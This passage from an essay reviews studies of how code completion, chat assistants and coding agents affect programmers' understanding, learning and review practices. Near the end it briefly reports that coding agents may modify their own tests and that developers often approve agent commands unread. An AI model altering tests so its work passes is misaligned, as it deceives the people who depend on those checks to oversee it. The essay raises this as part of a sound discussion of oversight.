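The modelled times allow for differences between the tasks and between people's skills. Per fault, participants took about 1.3 times as long in assisted code as in their own, and about 2.7 times as long in unseen code as in their own. (The paper's text gives the second ratio as "268% longer" and swaps the two kinds of code.)

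People understood the assisted code much better than code they had never seen. Some of that advantage probably comes from having worked on the problem, regardless of who wrote the solution, since participants had only read about the third task.

The gap between written and assisted code is less certain. Participants spent an estimated 22% less time per fault in their own code, but the plausible range runs from 1% to 38%, and the p-value was 0.043, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The 35 participants found 124 of the 140 faults in their own methods and 112 of the 140 in the assisted ones. General skill mattered more, as each extra point of self-rated coding ability on a five-point scale went with 37% less time per fault.

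### Remembering and understanding

For each fault they found, participants said whether they had noticed it because they remembered the original code. They said yes for 59.3% of the faults they found in their own methods and 34.3% of those they found in methods written with assistance. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that the test may partly measure memory.

Remembering code helps programmers find only some kinds of bug. Suppose an experimenter changes the last line of `average_price` to divide by `len(self.prices) - 1`. Someone who typed the original an hour earlier will probably notice the extra `- 1` at once. But the original line already had a bug, the division by zero, and remembering the line doesn't help anyone see it. Bugs in accepted suggestions are usually of this second kind, because they were there from the start. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much better authors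 are at finding bugs in their own code.

How people used the assistant also seems to matter. In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues measured how much of each assisted solution came from the assistant and how much of the task description the participant had copied into the prompts. Participants took longer to find each fault if they relied more on generated lines or copied more of the description, and longer still if they did both. Those who rated themselves as more experienced with language models also took longer. But participants chose how to work, so this doesn't prove that copying reduced their understanding. People who found a task hard may have copied more and understood less because of that difficulty.

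Participants had some sense of the gap. Of the 33 who rated their understanding of both methods, 12 gave their own code the higher rating, three rated the assisted code higher, and 18 rated them equally. Higher ratings went with faster fault-finding. In interviews, ten admitted to checking generated code only superficially in the experiment. "Tests pass, zap, done," one said. "That's a problem for my future self." Yet all the participants said they generally understood generated code less well.

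The programs were tiny, and the assistant was a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, which always got the grade task wrong on its first attempt when the researchers tested it. Participants often had to step in, which may have taught them something about the code. A stronger model could leave them with less to do and less to remember, or it could write code that is closer to what they expected and easier to follow.

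### Why two other studies found no clear gap

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, asked 15 graduate students to add two features to an unfamiliar sports application of 3,818 lines. The students had 30 minutes for each feature, first without Copilot and then with it. Their code passed an average of 4.2 of 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the application, such as what would happen if someone removed a certain block of code. They scored 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.59).

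Every student used Copilot second, after already spending half an hour in the same code. That should have raised their scores, unless they were getting tired, so Copilot may have reduced comprehension by more than the scores show. Also, with only 15 people, whose scores typically varied by about three points out of 15, the study would often miss a real difference of one point.

In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) had 21 students add user registration to an online shop, 11 with ChatGPT and 10 without AI. The students then sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered multiple-choice questions. They averaged 0.59 with ChatGPT and 0.62 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards they had to add a similar login feature without outside help. Only three succeeded, one who had used ChatGPT and two who hadn't.

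The researchers then sorted the students by how much they depended on AI. The eight "AI-steered" students, who needed AI to understand the system or plan the change, averaged 0.36 on comprehension. The ten who could understand and plan but often needed help with coding averaged 0.76, and the three who could do everything themselves averaged 0.73.

Part of the large difference between these groups, which the averages hide, comes from how the researchers sorted the students. They sorted them partly by the quality of their sketches, which also counted towards the comprehension score. Three of the AI-steered students had worked without AI, so using ChatGPT in the session can't explain their low scores. The groups show that students differ greatly in what they can do alone, but they don't show how the assistant affected them.

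Compared side by side, the studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest:

| Study | Test | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | Faults found in own method | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | Questions about own program (median) | 100% | 87.5% |
| Bergh and Vassar | Immediate recall of own tasks | 53% | 41% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Questions about an existing application | 52% | 48% |
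| Alakmeh and colleagues | Sketch and questions about an existing application | 62% | 59% |

Every result is lower with AI, and the gaps are larger when the test covers what the participants had just produced. This makes sense because other people had written nearly all the code in the two existing applications, so everyone had to learn it by reading, with or without AI. A feature in the sports application took about 75 lines, or 2% of the code the students worked in.

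Time may matter as much as authorship. Oertel and colleagues let people work until their code passed the tests, so those working without assistance spent ten more minutes on the problem. Qiao and colleagues set the same time limit for both conditions. If comprehension comes mainly from time spent thinking about a problem, assisted programmers could close much of the gap by spending a few of the minutes they saved studying the code, though none of these experiments tested this.

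Martin-Lopez and colleagues ran the largest of the five studies, with 69 people, 14 of them professional developers. Each person did one task with Copilot and any other AI tools they liked, and another without AI. After allowing for differences between people and tasks, the chance of a correct answer was about six percentage points lower with AI. The drop was largest when students wrote tests for a film database, which was also the task AI helped with most. Students who used AI for that task answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for those who didn't. But only 12 students did the task, so these averages are rough.

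### Cognitive debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for code they write quickly and have to clean up later. Cognitive debt applies the same idea to understanding. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines it as the gap between what a person or team understands and what they need to understand for present or future work. In online discussions, practitioners describe noticing the gap when they have to change the code or explain it.

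By this definition, a programmer who doesn't understand some code isn't necessarily in debt. Someone who generates a script to rename 200 files, checks the names and deletes the script never needs to know how it worked. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that no single developer has ever had to understand an entire system, as long as the team together understands enough to change it safely. But everyone may assume that a colleague understands code that nobody has read closely.

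In the study by Oertel and colleagues, the assistant saved about ten minutes per method, and searching the assisted code for faults later took 30 seconds longer. As a rough estimate based on time alone, a programmer could search the method 20 times before using up the saving. But participants also missed more faults in assisted code, about one extra fault for every three people. If each extra missed fault took more than about 28 minutes to deal with later, a single search would cancel the saving.

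That estimate is probably too high for a small method, because a few lines that have passed their tests rarely contain four faults. It is probably too low for a large system, where finding out how one method affects the others can take much longer than 30 seconds.

Postponing understanding is therefore reasonable when the code is easy to check from the outside, a failure would do little harm, and someone will have time to study the code before changing it. Eleven of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed already worked roughly this way, delegating more freely when a task was simple, unimportant or easy to verify. Postponing is a bad idea when someone may have to repair the code in the middle of the night, with little time to learn how it works, or when the programmer can't tell whether the code is right without understanding it.

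Good explanations can help programmers understand code they accepted. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes a tool called Ivie, which places short explanations next to code it has just generated. Programmers using it answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65.0% for those using a chatbot in the editor.

### What this implies for single lines

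None of the five experiments isolates the effect of code completion on comprehension. Two tested chat (Oertel and colleagues; Bergh and Vassar), and a third switched completion off (Alakmeh and colleagues). The other two let people use both chat and completion but didn't separate their effects.

Writing a line involves deciding what it should do, working out how to express it, and typing it. A chat assistant often does the last two. Ghost text does only the typing for Liu, who already has the line in mind, so Liu should understand accepted code almost as well as typed code. Typing may still help, though. One student observed by Prather and colleagues said that "typing out your own code helps you memorize little things and details". The slow accept, or copying a suggestion by hand, might therefore have some value. Researchers could test this by comparing how well people explain or change a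 line after writing it, copying it by hand, or accepting it with Tab.

Ghost text could be worse than chat for a programmer who doesn't already have a line of code in mind, because it can appear before they have put the problem into words. Someone using chat has to describe what they want, and the people who copied less of the task description into their prompts later found faults faster.

Some evidence favours accepting code in small pieces. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who asked a chatbot for snippets or help with syntax tended to understand their code better than those who asked it to write the code for them. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), a study of ten students, suggests that weaker performers tended to use large chunks of Copilot's code wholesale, while stronger ones were more selective. However, better programmers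 may simply prefer smaller pieces, which could explain both results.

Comprehension also seems to depend on what people do after accepting a suggestion. Qiao and colleagues split their students by comprehension score. The higher-scoring half switched from writing code (which included pressing Tab) to looking over the code an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the lower-scoring half. The lower-scoring half spent nearly three times as large a share of the session reading Copilot's output. Reading a suggestion may teach less than seeing how it fits the code around it, although students who understood more to begin with may also have been more inclined to look over the code.

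*An Eye for AI*, an eye-tracking study, reports that 35 professionals and students never looked at about half of the suggestions their editors showed them. This could harm comprehension only if they accepted some of those suggestions unread.

*An Analysis of the Costs and Benefits of Autocomplete in IDEs* tested the older completion menu more directly. In its experiment, 32 people worked with an unfamiliar library, some with autocomplete and some without. Those with autocomplete spent less time reading documentation and scored higher on a test of their knowledge of the library, but they didn't save a significant number of keystrokes. *Usability Analysis of Programming Assistants* concludes from the same experiment that the menu's main benefit is access to information, not less typing.

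So even the classic menu seems to have improved these people's understanding, and it was not mainly a typing aid for them. It may have helped because it shows the available names but leaves the programmer to choose one and build the line, whereas ghost text supplies the finished line. Emily accepted only one short line for her histogram, but to understand it she would have had to know why `range(0, 10)` puts the 8s and 9s in the same bar.

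## Do programmers learn less when suggestions write the code?

Understanding one piece of code is different from having a skill that carries over to code the programmer hasn't seen yet. A programmer who accepts `average_price` without understanding it can fix that by rereading the method, but one who never learned to ask what happens when a list is empty will miss the same crash in every later suggestion that computes an average.

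Programmers need skill to judge suggestions because each new one is unfamiliar when it appears. Skilled people don't always check, as the Clover students who accepted `count--` showed, but checking achieves little without skill. If accepting suggestions keeps people from acquiring skills, using the tool will gradually make them worse at judging it. To find out, researchers have to test what people can do without the tool, preferably some time later.

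### Learning an unfamiliar library

In a trial at Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a server.

After a warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They had to write a timer that prints a line every second while other functions run, then retrieve records and handle any that were missing. Everyone had written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had an OpenAI GPT-4o chat assistant beside the editor, which could see their code and would write the full solution if asked. Without AI, everyone then answered 14 quiz questions about concepts, reading code and finding errors.

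Anthropic's summary of the trial gives average quiz scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17, so one of those averages is probably slightly off. By a standard calculation, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points. People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. Four people without it ran out of time on the second task, which the quiz also covered, so their group scored higher despite finishing less of the work.

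The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (typically three, compared with one) and had to resolve them. Suppose someone writes the timer like this:

```python
async def tick():
    while True:
        print("tick")
        trio.sleep(1)
```

The last line needs `await` in front of it. Without it, the program prints without pausing, and Python warns that the call "was never awaited". A programmer who gets that warning has to find out what `await` does, while one who accepts a correct version from the assistant never sees it and may not notice when a later suggestion leaves `await` out. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the comparison between types of question wasn't planned.

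Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, complained that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes you "slower and dumber". It proves neither, because the assistant didn't slow people down and the quiz covered only one library, minutes after at most an hour's work. InfoQ (2026) reports a similar objection from the writer Tom Smykowski, who argued that the trial measures how people learn new things, not how AI affects programmers in general. He is right, but programmers often have to use libraries that are new to them, and that is when they are least likely to have a line of code in mind already.

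The participants also had little reason to study. Shen and Tamkin asked them to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150 regardless of their scores. Someone who expected to use Trio at work for the next year might have asked the assistant for more explanations.

### Six ways to use the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people who had the assistant into six groups:

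| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
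| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33%. Asking for explanations may have protected learning, but prior knowledge could also explain both how people used the assistant and how they scored, because the researchers randomly assigned only access to it. Someone who already knew asynchronous programming from another library could ask a precise question, write the code and do well on the quiz, while someone who was lost might hand over the whole task. Anthropic says this part of the analysis does not establish cause.

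The usage patterns also separated participants surprisingly neatly, as sharply as sorting them by quiz score alone and splitting them in half. The reported effect size implies that scores typically varied by about 21 percentage points around the average, so the two halves of such a group would average roughly 33% and 67%. Shen and Tamkin drew up the patterns after the trial, so the same patterns probably wouldn't divide a new set of participants so cleanly.

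Experiments that randomize how people use an assistant are better evidence. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) identifies six in which researchers steered some learners towards, for example, hints instead of answers. In four of them, steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. (For scale, the gap in the Trio trial was 0.74.) So the way people use an assistant probably affects what they learn, at least in subjects such as mathematics and engineering. But in one of the other two experiments, with programming students, a tutor that gave hints did no better than ordinary ChatGPT.

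The Trio trial also offers evidence on the slow accept, because nine people pasted the assistant's code and nine retyped it. Those who retyped it took about as long as people without AI, but scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted. The groups were small and people chose their own method, but the result counts against the idea that typing alone helps people learn.

Shen and Tamkin expect autocomplete to harm learning more than chat does, because the programmer doesn't have to compose a question. They didn't test this, and autocomplete might instead do less harm, because it often supplies one line at a time and leaves the programmer to plan the rest. The assistant in this trial could complete the whole task at once.

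### What students can do without the tool

Bergh and Vassar's experiment at the University of New South Wales is often cited as evidence that AI harms learning. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the programming tasks, compared with 69% for those with web search, but did worse on the recall tests afterwards. Two days later, 41% of the ChatGPT users couldn't recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the web search users. The ChatGPT users also considered only 45% of the code their own, compared with 81% for the web search users.

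The test included some general programming concepts, but much of it was about details of those particular tasks. A student can forget those details and still have become better at writing loops, for example. The ChatGPT users also spent an average of 16 minutes on the work instead of 24, and Bergh and Vassar acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of less time from that of less engagement. About half of the ChatGPT users pasted in its solutions, while the rest wrote their own code and used ChatGPT to check or debug it.

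Other trials found no harm. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (Kazemitabaar, 2023) reports an experiment with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, half of whom could use OpenAI's Codex to write Python. The Codex group scored 1.8 times as high as the other group on the writing tasks. On a test without AI immediately after the training, the two groups scored 61% and 63%, according to Contractor and Reyes. A week later the Codex group did slightly better, though not significantly. The Codex group may have lost nothing because every learner, including those who generated all their code, had to modify code by hand after each writing task.

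At the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Bassner and colleagues gave programming students a 90-minute Java exercise with unrestricted ChatGPT, an AI tutor that gave hints, or no AI. Both AI groups scored higher on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither learned measurably more or less. *Study Results*, the researchers' summary, also reports no significant difference in code comprehension. TUM's own account, *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, still warns that unrestricted AI may undermine the struggle that deeper learning needs. That may be true, although this trial didn't show it. A single exercise may change too little of what students know about Java for any difference to show.

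Contractor and Reyes also describe two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, in which students who practised Python with ChatGPT later scored 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations higher without it. Neither result was significant on its own. Across 14 trials with students, most of which covered other subjects, the average gain was 0.19 standard deviations.

In Contractor and Reyes' own trial, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later.

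The results probably differ from the Trio trial's partly because of what the researchers asked people to do. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly for their performance. Most students also used all the available time, so those with AI generally didn't lose learning time by finishing early. People can use the same assistant as a tutor or to avoid learning, depending on whether they want to learn or just finish. Paid programming usually rewards finishing, so the Trio trial is probably closer to working life, even though it involved only one library.

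None of these trials tested people more than about a week after they had used the tool. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites a review of personalised AI tools in computer science teaching, which found that most studies covered a single semester. We therefore know little about what students remember over longer periods, or whether they can apply what they learned to new problems.

### Knowing what to reject

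An older study shows how people use suggestions they lack the skill to judge. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 21 students in a first programming course as they used Copilot and ChatGPT to write a program that reports whether the user entered more positive or more negative numbers. All but one student finished within 35 minutes. In an earlier study of the same problem without AI, 11 of 31 students did not finish in that time.

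Eleven students had no serious difficulty. They mostly used suggestions for code they already intended to write, and ignored bad ones. One glanced at a suggestion, said "No I don't want that" and carried on. The ten who struggled accepted 34% of suggestions, compared with about 25% for the other students. One of them misread the task as counting odd and even numbers, and Copilot supplied nearly all of the wrong program.

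Another struggling student later described Copilot's suggestions as "just autocomplete stuff you would already type". In the recording, the student couldn't work out where the loop should go and ended up pasting in ChatGPT's entire program.

The researchers believe that the nine strugglers who finished would not have done so alone, and that most of the ten overestimated how much they understood. Students who lacked the skill usually found out by failing the exercise before AI, but with AI they could pass without finding out. However, the study had no comparison group or later test, so it can't show whether any of the students would have learned more without the tools.

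Prather and colleagues say the stronger students had "negative expertise", a term from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for knowing what doesn't work. A programmer who has it can dismiss a bad suggestion quickly, without first working out a better one.

### Which skills can programmers afford to lose?

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin partly accept this, and left code-writing questions out of their quiz because people can easily correct syntax errors with AI or a web search. Liu's comparison with a Chinese input method also supports the point, because the typist has to recognise the right character in a list but doesn't have to write it from memory. If programmers only have to recognise good code, forgetting how to write it may not matter much.

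A skill is safer to lose when something else would catch the programmer's mistakes. Static analysis can flag `self.prices.mean()`, and Python warns about a missing `await`, so a programmer can get by with a hazy memory of method names and some syntax. Programmers still need to spot the division by zero themselves, because nothing flags it until someone thinks to test an empty cart.

AI reviewers will probably make it safe for programmers to lose more skills. Sun and colleagues found that coding agents, when asked, could identify the flaw in their own code about 70% of the time. A person would still have to find the other 30%, which are presumably harder to spot.

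A stronger objection is that people may not be able to keep their debugging skills if they give up writing code. In the Trio trial, people seem to have learned debugging by making mistakes while writing code. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) quotes a developer on the "Catch-22" that using AI well takes experience engineers used to gain by working without it.

A little evidence suggests that people can learn to judge code without writing it from scratch. The two highest-scoring people in the Trio table had the assistant write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code. The beginners in Kazemitabaar's experiment generated code, practised modifying code by hand and did as well as the others. People may still need to change code and find out why it fails themselves, whoever wrote the first version.

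Some employers are trying to teach judgment directly. Adrian Harwood, who heads research software engineering at the University of Manchester, says in *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that his department never gives a junior a project to do alone. Senior engineers review the juniors' code, including the AI-generated parts, and teach them "how to police the tool".

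### What happens to people who already have the skill?

Experience did not seem to protect people in the Trio trial from learning less with AI. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior". But the participants were learning something new, so the trial did not test whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

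*Agents That Teach* (2026) argues that programmers learn less when suggestions write the code, because skills deteriorate without practice. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) links this concern to research on automation in aviation and cites a warning that people may not notice their own decline. The evidence on programmers so far is mostly self-reported.

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 eligible people answered both times. They propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting what AI produces. If engineers spend more of their day on this, they practise judgment more and write less code. That could maintain their judgment, or slowly weaken it if judgment depends on writing code regularly. The survey measured perceptions,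 so it can't show which happens.

Experienced people may learn more from an assistant than beginners do. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The seniors could presumably tell which parts of a draft were worth learning from.

To find out whether the same is true of programmers, researchers would have to withhold AI from a random group of professionals for months and then test everyone without it. Recruiting participants would be hard, since METR found that many developers were unwilling to give up AI even for individual tasks.

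## Does the comparison hold when an agent writes the whole change?

Suppose the shop now has a checkout page, and customers must enter a phone number before they can order. The programmer has to add a box to the form, check that the customer has filled it in, save the number with the order and write a test. The check might look like this, with the last two lines new:

```python
def check_order(form):
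    if not form["email"]:
        return "Please enter an email address."
    if not form["phone"]:
        return "Please enter a phone number."
```

The new lines copy the style of the ones above, but they have two faults. A customer who types a single space passes the check, because Python treats only empty text as missing. A customer who opened the page before the change sends no phone entry, so `form["phone"]` crashes.

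### One field, three tools

With completion, the programmer opens each file and starts most of the edits. With chat, the programmer describes the change, gets back a few blocks of code and has to find where each one belongs. With an agent, the programmer only describes the change and gets back perhaps 40 changed lines across four files.

| | Completion | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
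| Programmer decides | Where to make most edits, and whether to take each suggestion | What to ask for, and where each block goes | What to ask for, and whether to take the result |
| Has to read | A line or two, about six times | Two or three blocks and the code around them | Nothing, though the whole change is there to read |
| Can reject | Each line as it appears | Each block before copying it | Any part, but only after the agent has built the rest on it |

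The programmer can miss the faulty check in all three cases. With completion, though, the programmer sees the check in isolation while thinking about what counts as a phone number. An agent makes that decision itself, and the programmer may never notice that there was one to make.

Liu's rule can't work when an agent writes the whole change, because hardly any programmers have 40 lines of code in mind, though they probably do have a picture of the finished page.

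### Checking the page instead of the code

*The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) examined what students check when they program with AI. It recorded 11 students in two 20-minute sessions each, one with Copilot's chat assistant and one with Cursor's agent. In one session the students worked on their own project, and in the other they added a form to an unfamiliar golf application. The study divided the sessions into cycles, each covering what a student checked between one prompt and the next.

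| Share of cycles in which students read code | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own project | 73% | 29% |
| Unfamiliar application | 62% | 34% |

Students looked at the running application in 83% of cycles with the agent, compared with 47% with chat. When using the agent, they most often went straight from the prompt to the application, without reading the code or the agent's account of what it had done.

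Nobody used both tools on the same kind of project, so the 73% for chat and the 29% for the agent come from different students. But both groups read code in far fewer cycles with the agent than with chat. One group dropped from 73% to 34%, and the other from 62% to 29%. Some of that reading wasn't checking, because the researchers counted moving between files as reading code, and students using chat had to find the right place for each change. Students using chat also had inline completion switched on. Students' task results did not differ significantly between the tools.

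Comparing the page with the one the programmer pictured applies Liu's test to behaviour instead of code. This works well for a missing box or a misplaced button. It would miss both faults in the phone check unless the programmer thought to type a space or to send the form from an old copy of the page.

The students also wore headsets that measured their brains' electrical activity. An index of mental effort was higher with the agent, while a measure of motivation stayed close to neutral, even on students' own projects. Schutz and colleagues call this the "vibe paradox", because delegating the work saved no effort and left people indifferent to the outcome. These measurements are the weakest part of the study. The headset's signals are noisy, one combination of tool and project had usable recordings from only three people, and the team did not test the differences statistically.

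People may be able to finish a task by checking the page, but they seem to learn less about their code that way. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half had an agent that edited their files, and the other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines. The students then answered 12 questions about their own page, seeing only the snippets in the questions.

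Agent users built better pages in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a large gap that appeared in three of the four kinds of question. The exception was predicting the effect of changing a given snippet, which is arguably the closest to maintenance work. Everyone then extended their page with only the limited chatbot. The former agent users did little better than the others, and did worse once the researchers adjusted for the agent users' better starting code.

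Because the chatbot was so limited, the study in effect compares using an agent with writing most of the code oneself. An ordinary chat assistant might have left students knowing less. Oertel and colleagues tested ordinary chat and also found that people understood the assisted code less well.

The seven students who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who let edits through by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. The file-by-file group had also done better on a quiz beforehand, so prior skill may explain some of the difference. Their average was still below the chatbot group's.

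### What happens to tests and reviews?

Records from real projects are more encouraging. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they adopted agents. Their pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, and all three measures of testing improved by smaller amounts. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in projects with no agent activity. Awan concludes that agents probably didn't cause the changes in reviews.

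Agents commonly write descriptions and tests themselves, so those increases may reflect the tools more than the developers' discipline. The comparison group may also have used AI that left no trace, so the study can't rule out that AI made reviews less thorough in both groups.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) used the same collection of pull requests to follow 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' work. They approved more and scrutinised less as they gained experience. That might be complacency, but the agents also improved during 2025, and it makes sense to check better code less. If reviews were becoming more lenient everywhere, as Awan found, that could also explain part of the change.

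More tests don't necessarily mean that anyone relies on them. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests at largely similar rates whether or not they included tests. However, the pull requests with tests were larger, which may have made reviewers less willing to accept them.

The amount of code makes thorough review harder. Demirer and colleagues, whose GitHub study also covers agents, estimate that completion raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brings the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brings it to about 180%. These totals are sums of separate estimates for different groups of developers, so they don't describe anyone who went through all three stages.

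By the same method, lines of code rise to 17 times their earlier level and pull requests to 2.5 times, while releases rise by only 30%. The figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone. If total review time stayed the same, reviewers would have 40% as much time for each pull request and about 6% as much for each line.

Demirer and colleagues again point to human bottlenecks. In their model, an agent's output is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it, so a team that can review ten changes a day gains nothing if its agents produce more than ten. Their estimates fit that explanation, but they assumed the need for review and did not measure the time people spent on it. Deciding what to build or when to release it could also hold projects back. They expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if agents take over more of the later stages.

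### How professionals supervise agents

Experienced developers mostly keep control of the design, but not all of them read every line of code. PPC Land's *Why expert developers refuse to vibe with AI coding tools* describes a study in which researchers observed 13 of them using agents. All 13 either planned new features themselves or thoroughly revised the agent's plan. Nine carefully reviewed every change. The other four watched the program's output closely but didn't necessarily read the code line by line. These four were working on unfamiliar tasks, so they may have had the most to gain from reading the code, though it would also have been hardest for them.

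An agent's commands need supervision too, because they can do damage that doesn't appear in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Most respondents said agents had lightened their workload, which seems to conflict with the brain recordings, but many also found supervision mentally demanding. The sample was not representative of developers in general.

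Many developers now hand some of the supervision to other agents. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), review is the part they delegate most. In one arrangement, an "advisor" agent checks the work and sends problems back until it finds no more. Some developers still check the result themselves because, as one put it, "agents and humans catch different types of errors."

Teams also rely on automatic checks. *An Empirical Study of Core and Peripheral Developers' Use of Coding Agents* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 9,427 pull requests by agents and found that a project's core developers more consistently required the checks to pass before merging, while occasional contributors more often merged without them.

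In the project behind *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the operator could not realistically read all the code. They relied on a rulebook that grew as problems came up, and they turned confirmed faults into tests. The paper also cites a developer whose weekly commits had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000.

### Has oversight only moved?

A defender of agents can accept all this and reply that programmers now oversee the plan, the tests and the review instead of each line. *The End of Code Review* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its subtitle, "Coding Agents Supersede Human Inspection".

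The reply is partly right. Reading code is not a very reliable check, as the students who accepted `count--` showed. Someone who reads `check_order` today might notice the problem with the space, but a good test for it will catch the same mistake every time an agent rewrites the function.

Plans can save effort too. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that without a written specification, a reviewer has to work out the purpose of a change from the change itself. If the plan for the checkout page includes "reject blank or missing phone numbers", that one line deals with both faults.

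However, the plan has to contain that line. "Make the phone number required" sounds complete, and a programmer could approve it without thinking about spaces or old pages. For reviewing a plan to work as well as reading the code, the plan must spell out the choices that could go wrong, and someone has to think of them before seeing the code.

Written instructions that apply to every task may help with this. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that after agents arrived, code quality declined less in projects with more developed instructions, although careful teams may simply write more of them. However, Latif and colleagues cite an analysis of 238 instruction files, more than 99% of which had at least one recognised weakness.

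Tests have to be independent of the agent's own understanding of the task. An agent that thinks "required" means "not empty" might write this:

```python
def test_phone_required():
    order = {"email": "ana@example.com", "phone": ""}
    assert check_order(order) == "Please enter a phone number."
```

The test passes even though both faults remain. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* notes that agents may also modify their own tests, so a team needs at least some tests that the agent can't change.

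The checks must also catch different errors. Suppose, for illustration, that careful reading catches 80% of errors, tests catch 60% and a reviewing agent catches 50%. If the reviewing agent catches half of the errors the tests miss, the two together leave 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the errors, the same as reading. If it catches only errors that the tests also catch, they leave 40%, twice as many. A reviewing agent built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code is probably more likely to miss the same errors. None of these studies compared how many errors remain after each kind of oversight, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth.

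Finally, someone must be able to fix the code when the checks miss a fault. A programmer who reads the code learns something about it, but one who approves only a plan and passing tests may be no better prepared to fix it than Balepur's agent users. That matters less if an agent can reliably make the repair, but the programmer then has to judge the repair by the same plans and tests that missed the fault.

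In the phone number example, the programmer can avoid most of these problems by reading the 40 lines, which might take two minutes. At that speed, reading 10,000 lines a week would take more than eight hours, and reading 20,000 would take nearly 17.

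## Where do open-source projects draw the line between a typing aid and AI authorship?

Open-source maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, often get code from strangers. They can't tell from the code whether the contributor typed a line, accepted it with Tab or left the whole change to an agent. When Liu asked in 2025 whether a KDE ban on AI tools would cover Copilot's completions, few projects had a written answer, but many have one now.

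### What most policies require

In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub and found 245 with rules on AI contributions. They added 36 well-known projects and organisations and classified all 281 policies by hand.

| What the policies do | Share |
|---|---|
| Permit or encourage AI in code | 83.3% |
| Forbid AI in code | 14.9% |
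| Require a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Require contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| State that disclosure isn't necessary | 4.6% |

A high level of involvement means, for example, that contributors must review, understand or test what they submit. The search found a policy for only about one in eight popular projects, so the 83.3% applies to projects with written rules, not to open source as a whole. The classification also has no category for code completion, so we don't know how many of the 281 exempt it.

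Most of these rules are new. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, of which 84 dated from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half of them. Many disclosure rules depend on words such as "significant", "substantial" and "meaningful", so a contributor who has just pressed Tab to accept a suggestion has to guess whether the rules apply.

### Rules that leave completion out

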